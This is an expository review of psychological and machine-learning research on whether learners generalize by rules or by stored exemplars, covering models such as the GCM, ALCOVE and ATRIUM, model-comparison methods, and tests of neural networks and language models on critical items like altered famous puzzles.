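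A learner can compute similarity without storing the formula for it. In Kruschke's network ALCOVE, for example, the formula is built into how the network works. Even if a learner did store the formula, it would be a rule about how to compare things, not about what makes something belong to a category, so calling the learner "rule-based" would be true but uninformative.

In 1990 the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou argued that exemplar memory and abstraction are indistinguishable, because an abstraction can contain all the information in the exemplars. Suppose a category has two members, a green diamond and a purple circle. A learner could store them separately or store a summary that lists one green, one purple, one diamond and one circle. That summary would fit a green circle and a purple diamond equally well, because it doesn't record which color went with which shape. If the learner adds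 those pairings, the summary contains as much information as the two exemplars and can support any response that they could.

Hahn and Chater answer that a summary that keeps all the information about the exemplars isn't an abstraction, because an abstraction must leave out some information about particular items, which lets it cover new ones. They add that Barsalou's own examples lose information, because nobody could reconstruct the individual exemplars from them. This definition settles what to call the two kinds of storage, but it doesn't help an experimenter much, because a summary that leaves out only a little information will still produce almost the same responses as the exemplars.

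Hahn and Chater accept that different processes can give identical answers. Their example is a rule that Allen and Brooks discussed in 1991, under which an animal is a "builder" if it has at least two of three features: long legs, an angular body and spots. A learner who compares animals with a prototype that has all three features, and accepts any animal that matches it on at least two, gives the same answers. So does a simple network that adds up the features and responds when the total is above a threshold. Hahn and Chater classify the first process as rule-based, the second as similarity-based and the third as neither.

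Testing specific models seems more promising than testing rules or similarity in general. A rule theory predicts almost nothing until researchers specify the rule, and the same is true of an exemplar theory until they specify which items are similar. When a prediction fails, they can usually change that assumption and keep the theory.

### The same answers from a color rule and from examples

Changing the attention weights in the GCM can easily bring its predictions closer to those of a rule. In the dax example, a learner studied a green diamond (a dax), a purple circle and a purple diamond (both feps), and then saw a green circle. With attention split equally, the exemplar model gave "dax" a probability of only 0.47. If the attention weights are instead 0.9 for color and 0.1 for shape, still with c = 4 and γ = 1, the green circle is at distance 0.1 from the green diamond, 0.9 from the purple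 circle and 1 from the purple diamond. Its similarities to them are 0.670, 0.027 and 0.018, so the probability of "dax" rises to 0.670 divided by their total, or 0.94.

Suppose another learner applies the rule "green means dax" but presses the wrong key on 6% of trials.

| Item | P(dax), exemplar model | P(dax), color rule with lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Green circle (new) | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Green diamond (studied) | 0.96 | 0.94 |

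The models agree on the new item and differ on the studied one only because it matches itself exactly. If an experimenter showed each item 100 times, the exemplar learner would on average say "dax" about 94 times for the new item and 96 times for the studied one, a gap that often arises by chance. The experimenter would need about 2,000 trials for each type of item to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap with a two-sided test at the 5% level. A participant who had seen the green circle that often would no longer find it new. Pooling answers from many participants avoids this problem, but it mixes people who may be using different strategies.

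With a small change, the rule model can match the exemplar model on the purple shapes too. With the same settings, the exemplar model answers "fep" for the purple circle with probability 0.99, since the two feps support each other. About 200 trials per item would be enough to tell 0.99 from 0.94. But if the learner lapses on 7.5% of trials and says "fep" on 85% of those, perhaps because most of the studied shapes were feps, the rule model also gives 0.94 for the green shapes and 0.99 for the purple ones.

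If all the attention goes to color, the GCM gives 0.96 for both green shapes, so no number of trials could reveal a difference between them. Its distance is then 0 for shapes of the same color and 1 for shapes of different colors, which matches Hahn and Chater's D for the color rule. Hahn and Chater excluded D as a measure of similarity, but an ordinary setting of the GCM's attention weights produces it.

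### One exemplar model for many findings

In 2000 Nosofsky and Mark Johansen used this flexibility to reexamine several findings that researchers had taken as evidence for a separate system of rules or prototypes. Nosofsky himself had used one of these findings to support RULEX. It came from an experiment in which 227 people learned to sort items with four two-valued features and then classified seven new items. RULEX predicted how many people would give each pattern of seven answers, such as the pattern that follows from a rule about the first feature. The GCM fitted the average responses but failed badly on the patterns.

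Nosofsky and Johansen pointed out that the comparison between RULEX and the GCM had been unfair, because learners in RULEX can end up with different rules, whereas the GCM had assumed that everyone has the same attention weights. They divided the GCM's learners into five groups. Each of the first four groups put about 95% of its attention on a different feature, and the fifth spread its attention in the way that best separates the categories. This version had seven adjustable parameters and accounted for 88% of the variation in how often each pattern occurred. Most of its learners came close to using a single-feature rule.

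They explained a result of Ashby's in a similar way. Five people had sorted items that varied on two dimensions, and the best boundary between the categories was a diagonal with a slope of 0.6. All five drew flatter boundaries, as if they were biased toward a simple rule about one dimension. Ashby's team had predicted this from COVIS and thought that the GCM couldn't explain it. But the GCM already included the assumption that people learn to attend more to the more informative dimension, which also flattens the boundary. In one simulation, the slope was 0.56 with equal attention and 0.13 with the best attention weights. Shifting attention this way only improved accuracy from 68.3% to 69.7%, so it isn't obvious that people would learn to do it. However, ALCOVE, which learns its weights from errors, did shift attention in the right direction.

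Erickson and Kruschke's evidence for their mixed model, ATRIUM, was harder to explain with an exemplar model. Their participants saw rectangles of ten heights, each with a short line at one of ten positions. A cutoff on one dimension, such as height, separated two large categories, and two exceptions each had a category of their own. After training, people classified new rectangles. Two of these were equally far from the cutoff, but one was closer to an exception, so an exemplar model should give it the exception's label more often. ATRIUM predicted that people would apply the rule to both and rarely use the exception's label for either. They used it 11% of the time for the closer rectangle and 10% for the other.

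The display had included numbers giving each rectangle's exact height and line position. Nosofsky and Johansen suspected that people were comparing the numbers as well as the shapes, so they repeated the experiment without the numbers. They trained 156 students and analyzed the 96 who had learned the categories reasonably well. These students gave the exception's label to the closer rectangle 34% of the time and to the other 4%, as an exemplar model predicts. The table shows how much of the variance in people's responses to new items each model explained.

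| Experiment | ATRIUM (8 parameters) | GCM (3 parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with numbers | 97.7% | 89.9% |
| Repeat, without numbers | 98.5% | 97.3% |

The repeat shows that the GCM can fit this task, but it doesn't show that the original participants used exemplars. The numbers could have made a cutoff easier to state and apply, so participants who saw them may have used a rule. Erickson and Kruschke answered in 2002 with further evidence that people extend a rule to new items, even items that most resemble a known exception. Other researchers then proposed a modified exemplar model to account for this. In 2008 Kruschke, Erickson and Stephen Denton reported a new experiment that the modified model couldn't fit.

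Some of Nosofsky and Johansen's explanations required changing the GCM's sensitivity parameter (c), not just its attention weights. Lance Rips had asked people about a round object three inches across, halfway in size between the largest quarter and the smallest pizza they could think of. People said it was more similar to a quarter but more likely to be a pizza, presumably because they knew that all quarters are the same size. The standard GCM classifies it as a quarter. Nosofsky and Johansen matched people's answers by giving quarters a higher sensitivity than pizzas, so that an object must match a quarter almost exactly to count as similar. Changes in sensitivity also let the model reproduce the performance of amnesic patients, who categorize normally but recognize poorly, and a shift from prototypes to exemplars during training.

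They admitted that they had chosen several of these changes after seeing the data, and that a model with enough such changes could fit anything. Still, in a 1989 experiment where Nosofsky and two colleagues told people which rules to use, the GCM fitted the responses very poorly, while rule models fitted them well. The GCM did better when people learned the same categories without instructions.

### Checking how well models imitate each other

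If either of two models could have produced a set of answers, a slightly better fit may reflect only greater flexibility. Wagenmakers, Ratcliff and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing Model Mimicry Using the Parametric Bootstrap*, proposed a way to measure this, now known as the parametric bootstrap cross-fitting method. It works like this for an exemplar model and a rule model:

1. Fit both models to the observed answers to find the best parameter values for each.
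2. Simulate many new sets of answers from the exemplar model with its best values, each as large as the real set. Do the same with the rule model.
3. Fit both models to every simulated set, and record how much better one fits than the other.
4. Plot these differences separately for the sets that came from each model.
5. Check whether the difference in the real data looks more like those from the exemplar model or those from the rule model.

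A fuller version resamples the real answers before each simulation to allow for uncertainty about the parameters. The method corrects for flexibility because it doesn't assume that a difference of zero separates evidence for one model from evidence for the other. If the exemplar model usually fits rule-generated answers slightly better than the rule model does, then it should also have a slight advantage on real data from a rule user.

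The overlap between the two sets of differences shows how much the models mimic each other. In the dax example, suppose we use the gap in accuracy between the studied green diamond and the new green circle to infer which model the learner follows. With 100 trials on each item, the best cutoff identifies the right model only about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 2,000 trials on each item, it is right about 91% of the time.

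The last step requires a criterion for choosing between the models. *Decision Criteria for Model Comparison Using the Parametric Bootstrap Cross-Fitting Method* (Schultheis and Singhaniya) treats setting this criterion as a classification problem. *Multi-Model Comparison Using the Cross-Fitting Method* (Schultheis and Naidu, 2014) extends the approach to more than two models.

A quicker correction is to penalize each model for its adjustable parameters. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is

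BIC = k·ln N − 2·ln L

where k is the number of parameters, N is the number of responses, and L is the probability of those responses under the best-fitting version of the model. Lower is better. With 249 responses, each extra parameter costs about 5.5 points. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) charges only 2 points per parameter, so it favors more complex models. Both treat all parameters alike, even though one may change a model's predictions far more than another.

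Another check is to fit the parameters to some of a person's responses and test them on the rest. *On the adequacy of current empirical evaluations of formal models of categorization* (Wills and Pothos, 2012) describes a case in which a prototype model had fitted people's responses about three percentage points more closely than an exemplar model. When other researchers repeated the experiment and tested the models on held-out responses, the prototype model's advantage disappeared, probably because it had been fitting noise in the responses.

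### Predictions that parameters cannot reverse

Wills and Pothos argue that researchers should first ask whether a model gets the order of the results right, such as which of two items people classify better, and only then compare how closely models fit the data. A model can fit the data closely on average and still predict that performance falls when it rises.

Wills and Pothos also object to choosing new parameter values for every experiment or condition. In one study, seeing items before training helped people learn one type of item and hindered them with another. The GCM can reproduce this if its sensitivity parameter takes a different value in each of the four conditions. But it could then have reproduced the other three combinations of helping and hindering just as easily, so the fit is not evidence for the model. Wills and Pothos would count a success only if the same parameter values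 also work for all the other experiments the model is meant to explain. They credit SUSTAIN, a model that groups similar items into clusters, with seven such successes in its original publication.

Some predictions hold whatever the parameters are. In the dax example with γ = 1, the GCM's two probabilities simplify to

P(dax), studied green diamond = 1 / (1 + exp(−c·w₁) + exp(−c))

P(dax), new green circle = 1 / (1 + exp(−c·w₁) + exp(−c·(w₁ − w₂)))

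where w₁ is the attention to color and w₂ the attention to shape. The difference w₁ − w₂ can't exceed 1, so the new item's probability can't exceed the studied item's. They are equal only if shape gets no attention or if c is 0. A result in which people did reliably better on the new item would therefore count against the GCM at every setting. Better performance on the studied item would count against a rule with the same lapse rate for both. Equal performance is compatible with either model.

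Response times can distinguish models that predict the same answers. Suppose category A consists of the lines that are both long and steep. Someone following this rule who checks length before angle can reject a short line after one check, however steep it is, but needs two checks to accept a line. An exemplar model predicts the fastest responses for lines whose total similarity to remembered examples most strongly favors one category. In *Identifying Strategy Use in Category Learning Tasks*, Donkin, Newell and colleagues (2014) cite three studies from 2009 to 2011 in which rule models fit the response times but exemplar models did not.

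### Comparing 27 models of the same task

Donkin and colleagues tested how much the choice of models and test items affects conclusions about people's strategies. Their 62 students classified lines of different lengths and angles into four categories, separated by diagonal boundaries on a plot of length against angle. Researchers had widely used this task, believing that people solve it by combining length and angle rather than applying rules to each. But a person could do nearly as well with four simple rules: short lines are A, steep lines are B, long lines are C and flat lines are D.

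These rules conflict for a line that is both short and steep, but the usual training set contains few such lines. After 400 training trials, Donkin and colleagues therefore gave a 249-trial test in which about half the trials used new lines from the corners and center of the range. Someone using the four rules should guess between A and B throughout the short, steep corner, while someone comparing lines with examples or prototypes should shift gradually from A to B across it.

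The researchers fitted 27 models to each student's answers. Fourteen were rule models, and one assumed pure guessing. The other twelve combined length and angle, either by comparing each line with exemplars or prototypes or by using diagonal boundaries. Two of the exemplar models had adjustable response scaling and attention, so they had the flexibility that Nosofsky and Johansen had relied on. Donkin and colleagues then converted BIC differences into probabilities. With only two models, a difference of 1 point gives the better one a probability of 0.62, and 10 points gives it more than 0.99.

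A student's strategy counted as clear only if one class of models had a probability above 0.9. On that basis, 30 students (48%) combined the dimensions, 18 (29%) used rules and 14 (23%) were unclear. The usual practice is to compare two rule models with one diagonal model, using only the training items and no threshold. That would have put 89% of students in the combining group. The threshold explains part of the drop from 89% to 48%, because without it the combining models fitted 40 students (65%) better.

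The new lines and the extra models were most useful for telling the strategies apart when used together. With all the models and all the items, rule models fitted 21 students best. This number fell to 13 with all the models but only the training items, and to 5 with all the items but only the two standard rule models. Accuracy was little help in telling the strategies apart, averaging 79% for students whose best model combined the dimensions and 76% for those whose best model was a rule.

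The choice of complexity penalty mattered just as much. Using AIC instead of BIC reversed the majority, giving 34 clear rule users and 18 students who clearly combined the dimensions. So the experiment gives good evidence that some students used rules, but not a reliable estimate of how many.

Donkin and colleagues also checked whether their analysis was biased toward rules, since the rule models were more varied. In a model-recovery test, they simulated 62 students from a prototype model, using the parameter values they had estimated for the real students, and ran the whole analysis on the simulated answers. The analysis assigned none of the simulated students to the rule class. They didn't report the same test with simulated rule users, so the analysis could still have missed some real ones.

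Nosofsky co-wrote the paper, which presents the results as a challenge to the view that a single exemplar system is enough. Several students' answers divided the items neatly at a length or an angle, and rule models fitted these answers far better than any exemplar model did. But people can use more than one strategy without having two separate learning systems, and the experiment doesn't show that students could put their rules into words.

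### Whether trained networks belong to either class

Hahn and Chater's view that networks trained by backpropagation use neither rules nor similarity seems to conflict with later mathematical results. These concern kernel methods, the family that includes kernel logistic regression. The function that measures similarity in such a method is called the kernel. The link that Jäkel and colleagues found with the GCM is easiest to see with two categories and γ = 1, where dividing the top and bottom of the GCM's response formula by S(A) gives

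P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[ln S(A) − ln S(B)]))

This is the logistic function applied to the difference between the logarithms of the two summed similarities. Statisticians use the logistic function as the standard way to turn a score into a probability. ALCOVE applies it to the difference between two weighted sums of similarities, without taking logarithms, so ALCOVE is a form of kernel logistic regression.

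Pedro Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, extended the connection to almost any trained network. Gradient descent is the procedure of repeatedly adjusting a model's weights in the direction that most reduces its error. Each training example pushes the weights in some direction, and the push changes the output for a new item only if that item's output depends on the same weights. If we add up these changes over the whole of training, the final output for a new item x is

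y(x) = b + a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + …

The constant b is the output before training, and the sum has one term for each training example. The path kernel K measures how much the outputs for the two items depended on the same weights, added up over training. The coefficient a reflects how wrong the model was about the training example during training.

One example is a tiny network that computes y = w₁·color + w₂·shape, with green and circle coded as +1 and purple and diamond as −1. Both weights start at 0, and gradient descent on the squared error trains them on the three studied shapes, with targets of +1 for a dax and −1 for a fep. Training ends with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, so the output is the color, and the network classifies the green circle as a dax. Domingos's formula expresses the same output as a sum over the training examples. The kernel for two examples is the product of their colors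 plus the product of their shapes, if we include the length of training in the coefficient.

| Training example | Coefficient | Kernel with the green circle | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green diamond (dax) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Purple circle (fep) | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Purple diamond (fep) | −0.5 | −2 | 1 |
| Total | | | 1 |

So a color rule and a sum over examples both describe this network exactly. In the sum, the whole answer comes from the purple diamond, because the green circle is its opposite in both features and the purple diamond is not a dax. A psychologist would expect a different kind of sum, like the GCM's, in which the green diamond makes the green circle look like a dax.

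For real networks, Domingos's formula is exact only if the training steps are infinitely small. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) gives an exact version for ordinary steps, in which the trained model equals a combination of kernel machines, one for each step. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) shows that changing the step size during training adds only a scaling factor. In an ordinary kernel machine, each training example has a fixed coefficient, but in Domingos's formula the coefficients can depend on the new item. *The Quantum Path Kernel* (2022) notes that researchers still disagree about whether the result is a kernel machine in the usual sense.

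This doesn't refute Hahn and Chater, whose claim was about the process that produces an answer. To use Domingos's formula directly, a network would need its training examples and a record of its weights throughout training. The tiny network has only two numbers, 1 and 0, and would give the same answers if we deleted the three examples after training. The formula also applies to every network trained this way, including those that have learned a rule as simple as one about color, so it can't show that a particular language model generalizes from exemplars.

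## Test items that set a rule against a similar example

Exemplar and rule models can fit many of the same answers, but an experimenter can choose critical test items, for which a rule and the most similar training example give different answers. In *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences*, people learn to sort 12 invented words, such as "lonsink", into plants and animals. Every word ending in t is a plant and every word ending in k is an animal. Later they see "lonsint". The ending makes it a plant, but the most similar word they know, "lonsink", is an animal.

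A wrong answer to "lonsint" means little by itself, because the person may never have worked out the rule. The test therefore also includes words with a new stem and a familiar ending, which people can classify only by using the rule. Other words have a trained stem and end in g, where the rule doesn't help, so people have to go by resemblance.

### A perfect rule and a misleading resemblance

In 1991 Scott Allen and Lee Brooks avoided this uncertainty by telling people the rule. Imaginary animals were "builders" if they had at least two of three features (in one version six legs, an angular body and spots), and "diggers" otherwise. People practiced the rule on eight drawings and then classified eight new ones. Each new animal was the twin of a practiced one, identical except for its spots. Some belonged to the same category as their practiced twin, and others to the opposite category.

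| Practiced animal | New twin | Type of item |
|---|---|---|
| Six legs, round body, no spots: digger | Six legs, round body, spots: builder | Critical |
| Two legs, round body, spots: digger | Two legs, round body, no spots: digger | Control |

Both twins are new and the rule classifies both, so someone who only applies the rule should do equally well on them. Someone who instead compares them with the practiced animals should call both diggers. Thibaut and Gelaes report in *Exemplar Effects in the Context of a Categorization Rule* that Allen and Brooks found people classified the control items faster, more accurately or both.

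Thibaut and Gelaes point out that a person could produce this result without remembering any animal. Suppose the person checks the legs, then the body, then the spots, and stops once two features point to the same category. Changing the spots then moves an animal to the other category only if its legs and body disagree. The critical items therefore always needed three checks, while the control items needed only two. The control items also included all the animals with three builder features or none, which are the easiest to classify.

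In 2006 Thibaut and Gelaes repeated the task with the changed feature in the middle of the rule and compared only animals that needed three checks. The rule stayed in view on a sheet of paper throughout. The table gives error rates and median times for correct answers.

| Difference between twins | Errors, control | Errors, critical | Time, control | Time, critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spots | 6% | 10% | 1,519 ms | 1,576 ms |
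| Body shape | 3% | 45% | 1,644 ms | 2,270 ms |
| Spots or stripes, parts scattered over the screen | 17% | 32% | 1,505 ms | 1,647 ms |
| Same, without head and tail | 15% | 24% | 1,239 ms | 1,514 ms |
| Spots or stripes, whole drawing without head and tail | 6% | 10% | 1,609 ms | 1,531 ms |

When the twins differed in their spots, neither difference was statistically significant, although the experiment had about an 85% chance of detecting a 20-point gap in errors. When the analysis included the easier animals again, the error rates were 3% and 16%, a significant difference. So unequal difficulty probably explains part of the original effect.

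It can't explain the result for body shape. Other students judged 76% of the time that an animal with a changed body looked more like the original than one with changed spots. Here people got 45% of the critical items wrong, even though they had the rule on a sheet in front of them. They did about equally well on the two kinds of practiced animal.

A person who went only by resemblance would get every critical item wrong, and a person who used only the rule would get them all right, apart from slips. An average of 45% could come from a mixture of such people, or from individuals who use both. The response times suggest that at least some people used both. Correct answers took 0.6 seconds longer on critical items, so the resemblance seems to have slowed people down even when they followed the rule.

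### How the drawings and the amount of practice matter

Glenn Regehr and Lee Brooks argued in 1993 that the effect depends on the look of the whole animal. They found it when each drawn animal had a distinctive overall appearance, but not when only its parts were distinctive. It also disappeared when the twins differed in neck and tail as well as spots, which made them look quite different. Allen and Brooks found no effect with written lists of features.

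The scattered parts in Thibaut and Gelaes's experiments had no stable overall look, but the effect still appeared, once in errors and once in response times. This is weaker evidence than the body-shape result because neither effect was reliably larger than the corresponding difference between practiced animals. But *Perceptual manifestations of an analytic structure*, a McMaster University thesis, similarly reports that familiar-looking parts influenced people when there was no whole animal to look at, but not when the whole animal looked different.

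Five experiments by Brooks and Hannah, in *Instantiated Features and the Use of "Rules"*, also suggest that the similarity of individual features matters. New animals influenced people more when their features looked like ones from training than when their features looked new but fit the rule equally well. This happened even when people knew the rule from the start. Someone who practices checking for an "angular body" may learn what the angular bodies in the training set look like, as well as the general condition.

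The effect can persist with more practice. Practice makes people quicker at applying the rule, but repeating the same few animals also makes them easier to remember. The effect tends to be larger when people see fewer training animals and see each one more often.

Errors on critical items are stronger evidence against pure rule use than for stored exemplars. Hahn and Chater note that a critical item is an unusual member of its category by design, so a prototype model may misclassify it too. Correct answers count against the similarity measure the experimenter assumed, but the learner could still be comparing examples on another measure.

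### Rules that don't define a prototype

Hahn, Prat-Sala and Pothos (2002), in *How Similarity Affects the Ease of Rule Application*, objected that the builder rule encourages people to judge by similarity, because comparing animals with a prototype gives the same answers. They used abstract figures with six parts. Some participants got a rule with three necessary conditions: an inverted triangle on each side, a cross in the middle and a curly line at the top. Others got a rule that mentioned only the triangle.

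People saw 12 figures that satisfied their rule, then classified 96 new ones, half of which satisfied it. Some new figures closely resembled a training figure and others did not. Among those that satisfied the rule, the similar figures differed from a training figure in one part irrelevant to the rule, and the dissimilar ones differed in three. Close resemblance was equally common among figures that satisfied the rule and figures that didn't, so classifying by resemblance alone would give 50% accuracy.

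With the three-part rule, people made errors on only 7.6% of trials, so they were clearly using it. But among the figures that satisfied the rule, they made 46 errors on similar ones and 61 on dissimilar ones. They were also slower on the dissimilar ones, by 110 milliseconds in the first block of trials and 37 in the fourth, though this decrease wasn't statistically significant. With the one-part rule, similarity had no reliable effect on these figures, although a later experiment in the series found a small one.

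Brumby and Hahn (2007), in *Rules and Exemplars in Categorization*, describe a follow-up in which the computer told people whether each answer was right. Errors fell to 4.9%, but among figures that satisfied the rule, people still answered faster on similar ones (1,290 milliseconds) than on dissimilar ones (1,405 milliseconds). Hahn, Prat-Sala and colleagues (2010), in *Exemplar similarity and rule application*, concluded from four experiments that similarity influences people involuntarily.

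This is a problem for models in which people choose between a rule and stored examples on each trial. *Ignore Similarity If You Can* (2017) describes simulations of one such model. When it used only the rule, it made two errors on average and was just 5 milliseconds faster on similar figures. When it used only examples, it was 199 milliseconds faster but got about half the answers wrong. With feedback, the model learned to avoid the examples, so its similarity effect shrank. People's errors fell with feedback too, but their similarity effect remained.

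The critical items in this design are the figures that broke the rule but resembled a training figure, and they give less support to exemplar theories. If similarity to stored members of the category makes people more likely to answer "yes", these figures should produce more errors than dissimilar figures that also break the rule. They produced slightly fewer errors without feedback (92 against 107) and slightly more with it (70 against 60), but neither difference was significant. In the 2002 experiment, people also rejected them faster on average than the dissimilar ones in every block, perhaps because people take in a familiar-looking figure more quickly, whatever its category.

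### The cue-conflict, zero-shot and partial-exposure conditions

*Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2022) adapted this kind of test for neural networks, and the dax and the feps come from that paper. A small image classifier can't be told a rule in words, so it has to learn from labeled examples that color determines the label and that shape, the distractor, doesn't. The test item is always the green circle, a combination missing from training, and the correct answer is "dax". Separate copies of the network learn from three different training sets.

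| Condition | Daxes in training | Feps in training | Rule learner | Exemplar learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Green diamond | Purple circle | Depends on the preferred feature | Undecided |
| Zero shot | Green diamond | Purple diamond | Dax | Dax |
| Partial exposure | Green diamond | Purple circle, purple diamond | Dax | Undecided |

In the cue conflict condition, color and shape predict the label equally well, so the answer shows which feature the learner prefers. In the zero shot condition, the learner has never seen a circle, and the green circle shares a feature only with the dax. This condition tests whether the learner has learned to use color and can apply it to a new shape.

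Partial exposure adds the purple circle to the zero-shot set. A rule learner sees feps of both shapes and concludes that shape is irrelevant. An exemplar learner with equal attention to both features is undecided, as in the GCM example, where the probability of "dax" was 0.47.

Dasgupta and colleagues turn the comparison into two scores. If A is the proportion of correct answers on the missing combination, then

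feature-level bias (FLB) = A(cue conflict) − 0.5

exemplar-versus-rule propensity (EvR) = A(zero shot) − A(partial exposure)

FLB runs from −0.5, a complete preference for the distractor, to 0.5, a complete preference for the feature that determines the label. An EvR of 0 means the extra examples did no harm, as expected from a rule learner. A higher EvR indicates more reliance on exemplars.

EvR is hard to interpret without FLB. The table below applies the GCM to all three conditions, with c = 4 and γ = 1. The learner stores and compares examples the same way in every row, and only its attention weights change.

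| Attention to color / shape | Cue conflict | Zero shot | Partial exposure | FLB | EvR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 / 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.04 | −0.46 | 0.56 |

With 90% of its attention on color, the exemplar model has an EvR near 0, like a rule learner. But its high FLB shows that it would have classified items by color even without evidence that shape is irrelevant. EvR is easiest to interpret when FLB is close to 0.

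Dasgupta and colleagues call a decision rule-based if it uses as few features as possible and exemplar-based if it uses many. By this definition, a learner that compares new items with stored examples by color alone would count as rule-based, although Hahn and Chater would classify it as similarity-based.

### Checking the measure on models of known type

Dasgupta and colleagues first tested the scores on models whose workings they already knew. The items were points on a plane, in clouds centered 3 units from zero on each axis, with 300 points per category. One coordinate determined the label, but the two were otherwise interchangeable, so nothing biased the models toward either, and they performed at chance in cue conflict.

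A linear classifier, which can draw only a straight boundary, had an EvR of 0. Adding the product of the two coordinates as a feature raised its EvR. An L2 penalty, which discourages large weights, then reduced the EvR, and an L1 penalty, which pushes unnecessary weights to zero, returned it to 0.

Gaussian processes served as the exemplar models. They predict a new point's label from its similarity to the training points, and a lengthscale sets how far similarity extends. Their EvR was high, and shortening the lengthscale, which is like raising sensitivity in the GCM, made it higher. A neural network with two hidden units had an EvR between those of the linear model and the Gaussian process. Wider networks had a higher EvR, but adding layers while keeping the number of units the same made little difference.

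The score behaves as intended on simple models, but a high EvR might only reflect a network's sensitivity to the correlation between shape and label. In partial exposure, all the daxes are diamonds and half the feps are circles, which makes that correlation 0.58. To check whether the correlation was responsible, the researchers built other training sets with the same correlation, and accuracy on the test combination was close to the zero-shot level.

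This shows that a single correlation can't predict how a network generalizes. But the two versions aren't directly comparable. In the version with photographs, a quarter of the training examples in the test item's own category had the combination that was missing before, so the network no longer had to generalize to it.

### Results on film reviews and photographs

For text, Dasgupta and colleagues used film reviews from IMDb. The label was whether the review was positive or negative, and the distractor was whether it contained the word "film", which is about equally common in both kinds of review. They trained an LSTM (a type of network that reads text one word at a time) with 20 hidden units.

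Accuracy on the missing combination was 84% in zero shot, even though the network had never seen the word in training. It fell to 30.1% in partial exposure, giving an EvR of 0.54. But accuracy in cue conflict was only 19.7%, an FLB of about −0.3, so the network strongly favored the word over the sentiment. A learner that was undecided between a dax-like and a fep-like resemblance would score 50% in partial exposure. The drop below 50% must partly reflect how much easier it is to detect one word than to judge a review's tone.

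The image experiment deals with this problem better, because it covers six pairs of features. The researchers trained ResNets, a common type of image-recognition network, on photographs of celebrities labeled with attributes such as "male" and "wearing lipstick". EvR varied with FLB across the pairs, but the fitted line gave a positive EvR at an FLB of 0. So the networks had some bias toward using both features even when neither was easier to learn. Network size made no clear difference.

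This bias could make extra data harmful. Blond men are rare in the photographs. A small ResNet trained to recognize whether a person was male had 60.2% accuracy on blond men when its training set included all the other combinations of hair color and sex. Removing the blond women from the training set raised that accuracy to 75.1%.

The conclusion that standard networks were exemplar-based comes from older experiments on small networks trained from scratch for a single task. Pretrained transformers, which can also use examples in a prompt, may not behave the same way.

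### Examples in the weights and in the prompt

In *Transformers Generalize Differently from Information Stored In Context vs In Weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave transformers the partial-exposure test in two forms. The model had to classify the missing combination using labeled examples that it had either learned during training and stored in its weights or been given in the prompt.

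Transformers trained from scratch on artificial stimuli generalized mostly by rule when the information they needed was stored in their weights, but mostly by similarity to exemplars when it was in the prompt. The result for prompts fits the earlier calculation, in which an attention head gave "dax" the same probability as the GCM did.

Language models pretrained on ordinary text, by contrast, generalized from the prompt largely by rule, and larger models did so more. Chan and colleagues suspected that language itself causes this, because often only a few features of a sentence matter for what comes next. To test this, they pretrained small transformers on artificial data in which a few features determined the answer. These models then generalized more by rule from new examples in a prompt. So a transformer's earlier training at least partly determines whether it uses in-context examples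 as exemplars.

In *On the Generalization of Language Models from In-Context Learning and Finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) later compared the two sources of information in pretrained models. They either put invented facts in the prompt or trained the model further on them, then asked for simple consequences, such as the reverse of a stated relation. With some exceptions, the models drew these inferences more flexibly from facts in the prompt than from facts learned in the further training. Reversing a relation isn't the same task as partial exposure, and it doesn't separate rules from exemplars as cleanly. But the result is a reason not to treat "rules in the weights, exemplars in the prompt" as a general description of transformers.

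### Famous puzzles with a changed condition

Famous puzzles work well as critical items for language models because the internet contains many copies of them with their answers. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant tries to win a car by picking one of three closed doors. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and offers a switch. Switching wins two times out of three. In a modified version, the doors are glass and the contestant has picked the one with the car behind it. The most similar puzzle in memory has the answer "switch", but working out where the car is gives the answer "stay".

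This test needs controls for the same reason as the one with "lonsint".

| Version | Remembered answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original Monty Hall problem | Switch | Switch |
| Glass doors | Switch | Stay |
| Unfamiliar story: a shopper holds the box she can see contains her order, and a clerk offers another | None | Stay |

If a model gets only the glass-door version wrong, it can evidently solve the problem when the story doesn't resemble a famous puzzle. If it also gets the unfamiliar story wrong, the error may have nothing to do with the remembered puzzle.

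*Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) paired familiar, simple problems with versions that subtly changed a condition. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, two models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering, could lose about 60% of their performance when a single phrase changed. Results on the familiar versions rule out a general inability to solve easy problems. They don't show whether the models would solve the changed problems in an unfamiliar setting, so some of the loss could come from changes that made the problems harder.

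Both models date from around the start of 2025. Newer ones are far better at mathematics, so the figure is not an estimate of how they would perform. But it does show that being able to write out a long chain of reasoning didn't by itself keep a model from being misled by a problem's similarity to a familiar one.

The model may also have detected the change and treated it as a typing error. People often misremember puzzles, and someone who asks a slightly wrong version of a famous one may well want the usual answer. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as one way reasoning models override what a problem states. Its test set includes altered mathematics problems and redesigned puzzles, and in some cases the models' written reasoning treated a stated condition as a mistake, so at least some wrong answers come from correcting the question.

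An experimenter can tell the model that the wording is deliberate. If the model then answers correctly, that is some evidence that it had treated the change as a typing error. But the instruction also encourages closer reading, so a model that had missed the change might improve too. Persistent errors are easier to interpret, because the model no longer has a good reason to correct the question.

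People make similar mistakes. In 1981 Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many answered "two", although they knew the story is about Noah and had been warned that some questions would contain errors. They seem to have accepted a close match to a familiar question without checking every word. Given the warning, they probably didn't notice the error and answer the question they thought was meant.

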